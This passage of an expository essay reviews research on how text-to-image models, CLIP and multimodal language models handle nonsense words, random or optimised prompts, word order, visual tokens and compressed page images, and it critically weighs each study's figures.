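For each invented string that scored 1.0, Fraser then checked whether the model was retrieving something it had seen or constructing something new. Fraser searched the web for the string, looked for a place, species, product or other thing of that name, and judged whether the pictures showed an existing concept.

| String | Group | Recognisable part or referent | Fraser's verdict |
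|---|---|---|---|
| "skogum" | Phonestheme | "skog", Swedish for forest | Retrieved; the pictures showed forests |
| "drudgea" | Phonestheme | "drudge", as in the Drudge Report, a news site | Retrieved; the pictures resembled news media |
| "groomus" | Phonestheme | "groom" | Retrieved; weddings and grooming |
| "crashor" | Phonestheme | "crash" | Retrieved |
| "crashax" | Phonestheme | "crash" | Constructed; off-road vehicles |
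| "broomix" | Phonestheme | "broom", and "-ix" as in Asterix | Constructed; a Franco-Belgian comic character |
| "snudgeoid" | Phonestheme | "nudge", and "-oid" as in android | Constructed; humanoid robots |
| "gopis" | Random | Milkmaids in Hindu tradition | Retrieved |
| "coxen" | Random | Coxen's fig parrot | Retrieved |
| "wtxmtb" | Consonants | None | Probably an accident of the tokenizer |

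"Skogum" resembles the imagined case of the Finnish snow word. It looked like nonsense to its inventor, but a Swedish speaker could have explained it immediately.

Fraser applied the rule inconsistently, disqualifying "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain complete English words but keeping "crashax" and "broomix", which do too. Applied consistently, the rule would disqualify all three constructed words, because "snudgeoid" also contains "nudge". "Snudgeoid" probably produces robots more because of its ending, which it shares with "android" and "humanoid". That ending can have an effect even if no web page contains "snudgeoid".

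The perfect scores are also weak evidence for phonesthemes. Three of 200 strings survived (1.5%), compared with one of 50 consonant strings (2%). Fraser's explanations of the survivors came after the pictures, and they don't fit some of the averages well. The ending "-ix" is supposedly the strongest single cluster because it gave "broomix" its comic style, but strings with that ending had the lowest mean score of all eight endings, 0.295.

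It seems better to drop the sharp division. "Skogum" contains a whole foreign word, "crashax" a whole English one, and "snudgeoid" a familiar ending. These parts differ mainly in size. In all three cases the model probably combined what it had learned about parts of the string, and the combination can be new even when every part is familiar.

### How parts become one picture

If a string has parts with different meanings, the generator has to do something with all of them. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) measured how often Stable Diffusion draws two things when its input lies between them. They took pairs of nouns, A and B, and mixed their text embeddings:

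e = r · e(A) + (1 − r) · e(B)

They generated ten images from each of 1,000 mixtures, and counted a blend if a CLIP-based detector found both concepts together in at least two of the ten. This happened for 62% of pairs at the midpoint, r = 0.5, but only 14% at r = 0.1, because B usually dominated. Some blends were scenes, such as a calf in a cave, while others merged textures, as in an armoured spider.

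Matsuhira and colleagues then tested 242 English nonwords, such as "broin", which sounds like "brain" and "bone", and "blour", which sounds like "flower" and "flour". Depending on the method, between 55% and 71% of the nonwords produced blends of their two nearest words, but the highest figure came from very abstract pictures, in which the detector may find concepts that are not there. The team had replaced the usual text encoder with one trained to place a nonword near words that sound like it, and had left out nonwords that it placed too close to a single word. The result therefore shows that the generator can draw from a point between two concepts, but not that ordinary CLIP puts "broin" between "brain" and "bone".

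In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study what the encoder adds to the separate pieces. They point out that "housework" and "workhouse" both split into "house" and "work", so a generator that received only an unordered collection of tokens could not tell them apart. To test how much this matters, they replaced each token's embedding with its average over many unrelated sentences, which removes the influence of the rest of the prompt. They then had a vision-language model compare the resulting picture with the normal one.

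With separate tokens, the stripped version did at least as well as the normal one in more than 40% of comparisons in most settings, but usually in less than half. Averaging only over sentences in which the tokens formed the right word raised the figure above 50% in most settings. Adding each word's position brought it to about 65%, against 70 to 90% for the normal embeddings in the same comparison. So the three recent generators tested can often work from the pieces alone, but they do better when the pieces are merged into words.

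An invented word has no past sentences to average over, so the encoder has to combine its pieces when it processes the prompt. Spingarn and colleagues left misspellings and rare words out of one of their benchmarks because the generators often fail on them even with normal embeddings. Two older Stable Diffusion models almost always did worse with the stripped embeddings, even when these kept whole words and their positions. The models in the earlier nonsense-word experiments may therefore depend heavily on how the encoder combines the pieces, which "a sum of fragments" only roughly describes.

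### Kiki, bouba and the letters themselves

Some regularities may lie below the level of word pieces, in single letters and sounds. The great majority of people, shown a spiky shape and a round one and told that one is "kiki" and the other "bouba", call the spiky one "kiki". In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion make the same association. They invented 648 words, half from letters with sharp associations ("kitaki") and half from letters with round ones ("bodubo").

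The researchers took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "round" and "plump", and found the direction in CLIP's embedding space that separates the two sets. They scored each word by how far it lies along that direction, toward the "spiky" set. For Stable Diffusion, they scored the images generated from the word. A randomly chosen sharp word scored higher than a randomly chosen round one 77% of the time in CLIP and 74% in Stable Diffusion, compared with 50% by chance.

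Participants also tried to match pairs of generated images with the words used to produce them. They were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba", but only 55% for other invented words. The gap between 74% for the CLIP score and 55% for people may hint at a regularity in the pictures that people miss. But the comparison is uneven because the CLIP score averaged several images for each word, which removes much of the noise.

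Later tests started from shapes instead. In *What does Kiki look like?*, Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024) showed four models jagged and curved figures and found no effect in two of them. CLIP and GPT-4o showed the expected preference when they had to pick the single best syllable, but CLIP's preference disappeared when the researchers looked at its probabilities for all the syllables. Asked for two-syllable words, GPT-4o gave "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for curved ones.

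Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) then tested two versions of CLIP with more invented words in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*. Both versions matched real adjectives to the shapes about 80% of the time, but did little better than chance with the invented words. The paper also describes a Japanese replication of the 2023 method that found no effect, although Japanese speakers show a very strong one. Japanese links "p" with roundness in words such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby), whereas the 2023 test counted "p" as sharp. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the embedding method probably picks up links between spelling and meaning in a particular language's vocabulary.

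That would mean word pieces explain the result. An encoder that has learned from "spiky" and "prickly" could place "kitaki" near them without representing sharp sounds in general.

Models that accept audio as well as text partly associate the sounds of invented words with meanings. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, gave several of these models 2,930 invented words to judge on scales such as fast versus slow. The standard answers were based on human ratings of individual sounds, and the models beat the baseline on 68.4% of the scales. The highest correlation between a model's pattern of scores and people's was 0.579.

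Even a strong result would not have supported the hidden-feature claim, because people use sound symbolism too. The tests matter because they show that CLIP can respond to an invented word differently from how a person would.

### How people read the same strings

Verhoef and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises partly because people judged each invented word as a whole, while a tokenizer may split it anywhere. If it separated the "h" from "oh", the "h" might carry an association with sharpness that the whole syllable does not have.

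People also respond to the pieces of invented words. *When the meaningless make sense* (2026) collected ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how much Spanish pseudowords resemble real words. Those made from a real root and a real suffix averaged 3.88, and those with a real root and a false suffix averaged 2.86. *False memories from nowhere* (2025) studies invented words that people wrongly think they have seen before, and models each word as the average of the vectors of its five-letter sequences. Such a model can be useful for predicting people's responses even if it doesn't describe how they read.

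People and networks can both pick out parts of words, but they differ in how they use them. A reader can notice "jaros" in "uccoisegeljaros", recall the Spanish word, and still say that the string is not a word. An image generator has to draw something, and it combines traces of several languages according to how they occurred in its captions. It may also divide the string in different places than a reader would.

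Millière's and Fraser's strings are good evidence for the sensitivity claim, since they show that meaningless words can reliably affect a picture. Most of the successes also have an explanation that a person can follow, so there is little need to assume a hidden feature. The strings don't support the code claim, because people composed them and the models only received them.

The failures fit this explanation less well. Someone who knows the four languages would probably guess that "voiscellpajaraux" refers to birds, which is what DALL-E 2 produced, and would have no obvious reason to expect houses. Researchers could test the explanation directly by having such readers guess the subject of many new strings before running any generator on them. The strings worth examining for a hidden feature would be those that reliably produced a subject no reader had guessed and contained no piece anyone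 could trace to a real word.

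## The descriptions CLIP responds to best

In the experiments on invented words, researchers started with a string and looked at the picture it produced. With CLIP, they can also start with images and find which texts match them best, including texts a person would not have chosen, because CLIP assigns a similarity score to any text and image.

People use the same scores to classify images. To sort photographs of food, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle.", and a program compares each photograph's embedding with the embeddings of all the texts. The class whose text has the highest cosine similarity is the answer. Menon and Vondrick extended this method by having the language model GPT-3 describe each class, which gave texts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". The score of a class is then an average over its n texts:

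score(class, image) = (1/n) Σ cos(embedding of text i, embedding of image)

The descriptions raised accuracy, and it was natural to suppose that CLIP was looking for the round shape.

### Random words and characters

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, had doubts because some of GPT-3's descriptions were useless, such as "webbed feet" for the dish Peking duck. They replaced the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), using 30 such texts for each class. The table gives the average accuracy of a small version of CLIP on eight datasets.

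| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| One random set of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and random characters | 58.57% |
| Random characters only | 58.59% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |

With a larger version of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions were slightly ahead, at 69.14% against 68.95%. The last row of the table shows that descriptions of the wrong class made CLIP worse than no descriptions at all, so CLIP does respond to what descriptions mean, but correct descriptions added little beyond what random characters did.

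Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Any single wording shifts the embedding of a class name in some accidental way, and an average over many wordings cancels part of these accidents. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that "waffle" beats "pancake" by 0.01 on photographs of waffles, averaged over all wordings, and that each wording changes this margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. One wording then gives the right answer about 69% of the time. For the average of 30 independent wordings the standard deviation is

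0.02 / √30 ≈ 0.0037

and the right answer wins 99.7% of the time. The real gain was little more than one percentage point, so most of CLIP's mistakes must have causes that rewording does not remove.

Two further results fit this explanation. When Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching GPT-3 description of each class instead of the average, accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the accuracy with plain class names. If CLIP had been checking for the described features, using the best match should have helped. They also tried adding random noise to the embeddings of the class names, but this brought no notable benefit, as expected, because noise centred on one wording's embedding averages back to that embedding.

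But averaging can hide what the meaning of the descriptions contributes. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the class names from the descriptions. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, randomly assigned descriptions scored 0.08%, no better than guessing, while descriptions a language model had written for each class scored 11.65%. Descriptions selected for how well CLIP used them to separate similar classes scored 50.10%, partly because the class names had already narrowed the choice to three candidates.

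With the class names restored to every text, 20 selected descriptions per class reached 58.6% on satellite images, compared with 44.3% for random strings. On birds, the figures were 56.3% and 52.4%, and on ImageNet both reached 63.3%. The comparison is uneven because selecting the descriptions required labelled example images, which random strings do not need. Still, sensible descriptions can help CLIP if someone chooses them by measurement, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2023 result. Random strings remain in use as a control, for example in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025).

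The random strings are weak evidence for the sensitivity claim. They affect CLIP's accuracy, but almost any set works about as well as any other, so no particular string carries information.

### "Click to enlarge"

A more open search lets a program write the descriptions. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, trained the language model Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning to describe classes in ways that an image-text encoder scores highly. The reward for a description was

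reward = τ · (average cosine similarity to images of the class) − β · KL

where τ is a fixed scaling factor and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original Mistral. They repeated this for seven encoders, CLIP among them, and six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars.

Two training runs on Chihuahuas show how the encoders differed. Both began with general facts about the breed. When CLIP scored the descriptions, Mistral kept describing a small dog from Mexico. With SigLIP, a later encoder from Google, Mistral drifted towards personal stories, and near the end of training it was writing about "my Chihuahua dog Huey", who had died. Other descriptions for SigLIP resembled photo credits or website instructions, such as "Click to enlarge".

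In 33 of the 42 combinations of encoder and dataset, the new descriptions gave better accuracy than 80 standard templates. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues then used ChatGPT to separate the descriptions that were informative about the class from those that were not. ChatGPT agreed with a manual check about 86% of the time. In 26 of the 33 cases, the uninformative descriptions either accounted for almost all of the gain or produced a considerable gain alone. For CLIP on flowers, accuracy was 63.31% with the templates, 72.19% with the uninformative descriptions and 73.77% with the informative ones. Even the informative descriptions often concerned something not visible in the photograph, such as the continent where a bird lives.

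Averaging does not explain these gains well, because the standard method averaged over 80 texts and the new one over only 25. Some of the improvement may come from naming the category, as "dog" does in "My Chihuahua dog". Roth and colleagues found that adding a category such as "food" or "breed" to a single text raised average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%. The reward also measures similarity only to images of the right class, so a phrase that suits any photograph on the web scores as high as one that suits only Chihuahuas.

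Esfandiarpoor and colleagues ran a small test that avoids most of these problems. They used one text per dog breed, with and without "Click to enlarge." at the end. Adding the phrase raised SigLIP's accuracy from 77.23% to 78.24% but lowered CLIP's from 58.52% to 58.26%. Two other web-style templates also helped SigLIP and not CLIP. Such phrases probably help SigLIP because they appear in captions copied from web pages. SigLIP's training data is not public, but the researchers note that many of its texts came from software that reads the writing inside images, which they suggest as a possible source.

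This is closer to the imagined "7K" catalogue numbers than to anything in the DALL-E 2 debate. People can read "Click to enlarge", but they would not use it to tell two breeds of dog apart. The phrase must alter how SigLIP encodes the breed names, because adding the same amount to every breed's score would not change the ranking. People do not use this regularity, and it gives the hidden-feature claim some support. But the gain is one percentage point on one dataset, and anyone who has used the web can understand where it probably comes from.

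The experiment could not have found gibberish, because the KL penalty kept Mistral close to ordinary English. When the researchers relaxed the penalty for birds and flowers, the descriptions became less informative in most cases.

### A search with no reward for readability

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, removed the language model altogether. Their method, PEZ, looks for eight tokens whose combined CLIP embedding is as close as possible to that of a given image. It starts with eight randomly chosen token embeddings and repeats four steps 3,000 times:

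1. Replace each of the eight embeddings with that of the nearest real token.
2. Measure 1 minus the cosine similarity between the resulting text and the image.
3. Calculate in which direction each token's numbers would have to change to reduce this value.
4. Apply the change to the original, unrounded embeddings, and keep these for the next round.

At the end, the method rounds to real tokens once more. The fourth step lets many small changes accumulate until they are large enough to switch a token.

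The results mixed ordinary words with gibberish. For a photograph of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt contained "campfire" and "milkyway". A prompt for an artist's style had "watercolor" and "stargazing" beside "resonvillains" and "fiberlilycamila". Some prompts contained emoji, and one emoji seemed to stand for the picture's trees and colours.

When Wen and colleagues gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion, the new images resembled the originals. They measured the similarity with a larger CLIP model that the search had not used, and it was 0.697 for images from the web. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that combines an automatic caption with phrases from a large collection, scored 0.707 with up to 77 tokens, but only 0.539 when limited to eight. The search therefore captures a lot about an image in a short prompt. However, the larger model belongs to the same family as the encoder that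 guided the search, and may share some of its quirks.

Much of the gibberish is made of familiar pieces. "Fiberlilycamila" is "fiber", "lily" and the name "Camila" without spaces. This can happen because CLIP has one token for letters inside a word and another for the same letters at the end of a word. "Internationalwomensday", from the same prompt, looks like a hashtag. Nothing in the search rewarded spaces, grammar or common words.

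The match with CLIP's image embedding kept improving as prompts got longer, but Stable Diffusion's pictures were best with about 16 tokens. The additional tokens apparently improved the match in ways that did not help to draw the picture. An experimenter could test what the strange tokens contribute by replacing only those with random ones and measuring how much the pictures change.

More recent methods suggest that the gibberish is unnecessary. *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) has a language model write the prompt while CLIP scores the options, and reports readable prompts that outperform those of earlier methods. *EDITOR* (2025) starts from an automatic caption, improves its embedding, and converts the result back into a sentence. From a picture made with "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", it recovered "an astronaut rides on a horse in space". It also described a slice of pie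 as a piece of cake, and one of its captions begins with the nonsense word "araffe", perhaps a quirk of the captioning program. Readable prompts are not always accurate, but if they work at least as well as the gibberish, the gibberish need not hold anything that words cannot express.

The older kind of search still produces gibberish. *POET* (2025) adapted the method to sets of images and again found informative words and a few gibberish ones. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes the gibberish to adjusting continuous embeddings, which often end up in regions that match no valid token. The nearest valid token may then be one that no writer would choose.

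### Horses, grass and word order

PEZ's prompts are lists of words, and a list can do nearly as well as a sentence if the encoder pays little attention to word order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by showing models a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the right caption in 56% of cases for spatial relations and 61% for verbs, where guessing would get 50%. Another model, BLIP, gave the wrong caption in the horse example a probability of 81%.

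They also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and tested how well the models matched the shuffled captions with images. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. This suggests why training had not corrected the problem. A training batch almost never contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can usually pick the right caption by recognising a horse and some grass.

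*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gave a more precise explanation, using simple scenes in which each object had its own colour or other attribute. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped only 50 to 56% of the time, which is at or near chance. Yet simple classifiers trained on its embeddings could name a given object's attribute with 95 to 100% accuracy, from the image alone or from the text alone. The image and text embeddings both hold the information, but in forms that do not align with each other. A linear transformation of the text embeddings recovered part of this information.

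In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer encoders. They tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder on pairs of images and captions that differed only in which object had which property. A model passed if it matched both images and both captions correctly. With the usual single comparison of whole image and whole caption, average scores were 1–9%. When they cut the images into regions, split the captions into phrases and matched these separately, scores rose to 25–56% without further training. Scores improved most for colours, but sizes remained difficult.

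Larger and newer encoders have not solved the problem. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 encoders with the same kind of four-way comparison, using 80 complex scenes edited one detail at a time. The best encoder, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% of the tests, below the 16.7% expected by chance. The encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the tests in which one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of those in which two objects exchanged colours. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which processes text and image together, passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 tests.

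Delisle and Perona take the scores far below chance as a sign that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong arrangement. A simpler explanation is that an encoder may be unable to tell the arrangements apart but score one of the two captions higher with any picture. It would then choose that caption both times, get one picture wrong and fail every test, whereas random guessing would pass one in six. Such a bias appears in Delisle and Perona's data from an older benchmark, where CLIP identified "on" correctly in 92.2% of cases and "under" in only 22.3%.

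People rely on word order when they read, but CLIP's similarity score depends little on it, which is the reverse of a hidden feature. A string that looks chaotic to a reader can therefore score much the same as a sentence containing the same words.

### Concepts as weighted lists of words

The title of *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, by Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), suggests a private vocabulary, but the paper describes a way to express a generator's concepts in ordinary tokens. For a concept such as "snake", the researchers had Stable Diffusion draw 100 pictures. They then trained a small network to give each token in CLIP's vocabulary a weight αᵢ, so that the weighted sum of the embeddings wᵢ,

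w* = Σ αᵢwᵢ

would lead Stable Diffusion to reproduce those pictures. They kept the 50 tokens with the largest weights.

Some links in the lists are surprising. The snake in one picture was partly a twisted "gecko", and a picture of sweet peppers drew on "fingers", which have a similar shape. "Crane" combined the machine with the bird, so the machine's structure changed when the researchers reduced the weight of "stork". The list for "rapper" was largely made up of famous rappers.

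Chefer and colleagues argue that such links go beyond associations in text. That is plausible for peppers and fingers, but less convincing for their example of a camel that takes its colour and texture from "cashmere". "Camel" is a common colour name for cashmere coats, so the model could have learned that link directly from shop captions.

PEZ and the new method draw on the same vocabulary, which makes them useful to compare. For "medieval village life", PEZ found "moderated", "humpday" and "giftideas", while the new method found "caravan", "peasant" and "farming". In a survey with 160 responses, 70% preferred the new method's lists as a description of the pictures, 3.1% preferred PEZ's, and the rest chose automatic captions. The weighted lists also reproduced the pictures better, with an FID of 9.8 against 18.2 for PEZ. PEZ's descriptions were therefore both less readable and less accurate,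 although the weights and the 50 tokens allowed the new method to express more.

The design of the search partly determines how readable the result is. The small network calculates each weight from the token's embedding, so tokens with similar embeddings tend to get similar weights. When Chefer and colleagues trained the weights directly instead, the pictures matched much less well. *CusConcept* (2024), a later method that also builds concepts from a vocabulary, produced images with almost none of the intended content when its weights were trained directly.

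Repeating the search with different pictures and starting points preserved 72 to 80% of the ten most important tokens, so the lists are fairly stable. But a token's effect depends on the others in the list. On its own, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw Link, the video game character. In the list for "bridge", it adds a solid connection between the two sides.

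## How language models store images as tokens

The texts that CLIP matches best with an image may be odd, but they consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A language model that accepts images receives them as a series of embeddings called visual tokens, which don't have to match the embedding of any word.

### From patches to vectors

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a simple model of this kind from two existing networks. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into 256 lists of numbers, one for each patch of a 16-by-16 grid. A small adapter converts each list to the length that the language model Gemma-2-2b expects. The converted lists then stand in front of the user's words, so that the language model receives

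p₁, …, p₂₅₆, e₁, …, eₙ

where each p comes from a patch and each e from a word or word piece. Every e has to be one of the embeddings in the model's vocabulary, whereas a p can lie anywhere in the space.

Training doesn't push the patches towards words either. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, trained nine such models by adjusting only the connecting network, so as to minimise

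loss = − Σ log P(next token of the caption | earlier tokens, picture)

The loss depends only on the output text, so training does not penalize a vector for lying far from every word's vector if it leads to the right caption.

### Looking for the nearest words

Researchers have tried to read visual tokens by looking for words with similar vectors. The simplest method compares a visual token with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Another, the logit lens, treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer and looks up which token the model would produce next. Both methods can return only single vocabulary tokens, which are often fragments of words. Each also uses the same set of vocabulary vectors at every layer, although the visual token's vector changes from layer to layer.

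LatentLens instead compares visual tokens with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the words' vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 contexts per token. To read a visual token, LatentLens finds the five stored vectors, from any layer, with the highest cosine similarity to it, and returns their words and the descriptions containing them. For a patch that shows part of a clock tower, it might return "clocks" from "stone tower with gold clocks".

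The difference is easy to see when a picture contains writing. On a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned "potato". The logit lens had found a likely next word, which is weak evidence of what the patch itself holds.

To count the successes, the team showed GPT-5 each picture with the patch marked, along with the five words. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the words matched something visible in the marked area, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. Across the nine trained models and six existing ones, averaged over the layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the vocabulary comparison and 24% with the logit lens. Results for the six existing models ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to between 33% and 35% for two of the larger ones.

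All three methods had five attempts, so the comparison between them is reasonable, but the 68% is harder to interpret. As an illustration, suppose that a random word from the descriptions fits some part of a picture 10% of the time. At least one of five random words would then fit with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Descriptions of pictures contain many words, such as "wall" and "white", that suit many scenes. When Krojer and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the stored vectors, the share for three of the models fell only from 72% to 58%. They infer that a smaller collection describes the same content less precisely, which is plausible, but a lenient criterion would also produce this result. Giving the judge words retrieved for a different picture would show how much of the score is due to chance. People agreed with GPT-5's verdicts fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement),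 but they applied the same criterion.

### Where pictures and words meet

Venhoff and colleagues asked at which layer visual tokens start to resemble the language model's own features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned collection. Each feature has a short description based on the texts in which it is active. The team left Gemma unchanged when they connected it to CLIP, so they could use autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's processing of text.

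In the early layers, the autoencoders rebuilt the visual tokens poorly and used many features. By around layer 18 of 26, both the error and the number of active features had settled at lower levels, and the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture much more often. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that visual information becomes language-like only in the middle-to-late layers.

LatentLens seems to contradict this, because it found suitable words even for visual tokens that had just entered the model, but the two studies made different comparisons. Venhoff and colleagues compared each layer's visual tokens with features of text at the same layer, whereas LatentLens could match them with text from any layer. It found that visual tokens entering the model were often closest to text from layers 8 to 16. The adapter apparently produces tokens that are more like words the model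 has already interpreted in a sentence than words it has yet to process. This would explain why visual tokens in early layers differ from text in those layers but resemble text in later ones.

The late alignment may also depend on the model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested the same idea and found that the delay does not occur in every language model. In a more exploratory analysis of LLaVA 1.5, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that for most subjects examined, pictures and text shared some of their strongest features.

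### English in the middle layers

Other kinds of input besides pictures also end up near English words. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space, where things with similar meanings lie close together. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain region that combines information from different senses.

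When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until layer 31, near the end of the network. In Python lists, the vectors at the commas were close to "and", the word an English speaker would use there. The result was weaker for images. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black squares, the nearest vocabulary token was the right colour word only a little over 20% of the time, even at the best layers.

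This account is not specific to English. Baichuan-2, which learned mostly from Chinese, passed through Chinese when it processed English. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clearly dominant language in its middle layers, although its vectors for a sentence and its translations were still similar.

A vector can lie near an English word without the model making any use of that fact, so Wu and colleagues also changed the vectors and recorded what happened to the output:

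| Input | Change to the internal vectors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Shift from "three" towards "two" after the plus sign | The model wrote "4=1+2+1" or the equivalent in up to about 90% of 846 cases |
| Python calls of the form "range(end)" | Add "start", subtract "end" | The model wrote "range(0, end)" in up to 67% of 159 cases |
| Pictures with two colours | Replace the patches of one colour with the word vector for a new colour minus that of the old one | The model named the new colour and the untouched one correctly in over 80% of 48 cases |

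The sums are the most convincing case, because the model added "+1" to make the equation true again instead of repeating the word that the researchers had inserted. In the colour test, a model that only repeated the inserted word would have got the second colour wrong.

Steering across languages worked less well than Wu and colleagues suggest. They added the difference between "Good" and "Bad" while Llama-3 continued Spanish texts, and the average sentiment score rose from 0.143 to 0.159. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.139, but the scores varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 0.025. In Chinese, the positive direction had almost no effect (0.178 against 0.179).

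### What a nearby word leaves out

The colour experiment shows that a vector built from English words is enough to make the model report a colour, but it doesn't rule out that the original patch held other information. The nearest word to a patch from a photograph of a clock could be "clocks" even if the patch also held the position of the hands, the time of day and the texture of the stone.

If a visual token has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its nearest word, then 0.5² = 25% of the token vector's squared length lies along the word's direction, and the other 75% lies at right angles to it. This remainder may be noise, fine visual detail, or something that affects the answer in a way nobody has described, and the similarity score doesn't show which.

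A nearest-word search also returns five words for any vector, even a random one, and those words can come only from the collection the researchers supplied. Photograph captions rarely mention details such as the statistical texture of a surface, so LatentLens would probably miss them. Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better because their error measures what they fail to rebuild, but their descriptions also come from text. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether the meanings they found affect what a model does.

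### A page of text in 100 vectors

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, measured how much of a known text they could recover from visual tokens. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to process long documents, since a language model's computation grows faster than the length of its input. They fed pages to an encoder as images and trained a small language model to write out the text from the resulting visual tokens.

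Their encoder first cuts a page into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and then merges the patches so that only one vector remains for every 16. Take a page of 968 text tokens, which is about average for the test pages with 900 to 1,000 tokens, and resize it to 640 by 640 pixels:

640 / 16 = 40 patches along each side, or 40² = 1,600 patches

1,600 / 16 = 100 visual tokens

968 / 100 ≈ 9.7 text tokens for each visual token

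The model reproduced pages of this length with 96.8% precision. If that is the share of correct tokens, it got about 937 right and 31 wrong. At 512 by 512 pixels, the same page becomes 64 visual tokens, and the ratio of text tokens to visual tokens rises to 15.1. Precision falls to 85.9%, which is about 136 errors on the same assumption.

The whole test used 100 English pages:

| Text tokens on the page | Pages | Precision with 100 visual tokens | Precision with 64 visual tokens |
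|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 7 | 98.5% (6.7×) | 96.5% (10.5×) |
| 700–800 | 28 | 97.3% (7.5×) | 93.8% (11.8×) |
| 800–900 | 28 | 96.8% (8.5×) | 83.8% (13.2×) |
| 900–1,000 | 14 | 96.8% (9.7×) | 85.9% (15.1×) |
| 1,000–1,100 | 11 | 91.5% (10.6×) | 79.3% (16.5×) |
| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 89.8% (11.3×) | 76.4% (17.7×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 87.1% (12.6×) | 59.1% (19.7×) |

Wei and colleagues put the limit for nearly complete recovery at about ten text tokens per visual token. But at almost the same ratio, short pages with 64 visual tokens scored 96.5%, while longer pages with 100 scored 91.5%. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is because longer pages have more complicated layouts and small letters blur when the program shrinks the page.

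One visual token can replace about ten text tokens because its vector can hold far more information than a text token carries. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so each text token carries at most log₂(129,000) ≈ 17 bits. The page's 968 text tokens therefore hold at most 968 × 17 ≈ 16,500 bits, or about 165 bits for each of the 100 visual tokens. A vector of 1,000 values with 16 bits each, for example, can hold 16,000 bits. Text tokens also become long vectors, but only about 129,000 different ones occur at the input, so most of their capacity is unused. The image encoder uses slightly more of the capacity than text tokens do.

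Compressing text into a small number of vectors does not require images. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (Zhuang, Liang et al., 2026) cites a text-only method, Context Cascade Compression, in which a small language model condenses a text into vectors and a larger one recovers it. At a compression ratio of 20, its accuracy was 98%, compared with about 60% for DeepSeek-OCR.

### Reading or guessing

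A model that knows English can guess a blurred word from the words around it, so high precision doesn't prove that every letter was in the vectors. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* by making the text harder to guess. They replaced words with absurd ones, shuffled the letters within some words, and generated pages of random letters.

| Text on the page | 64 visual tokens | 100 visual tokens | 256 visual tokens |
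|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd replacements for key words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
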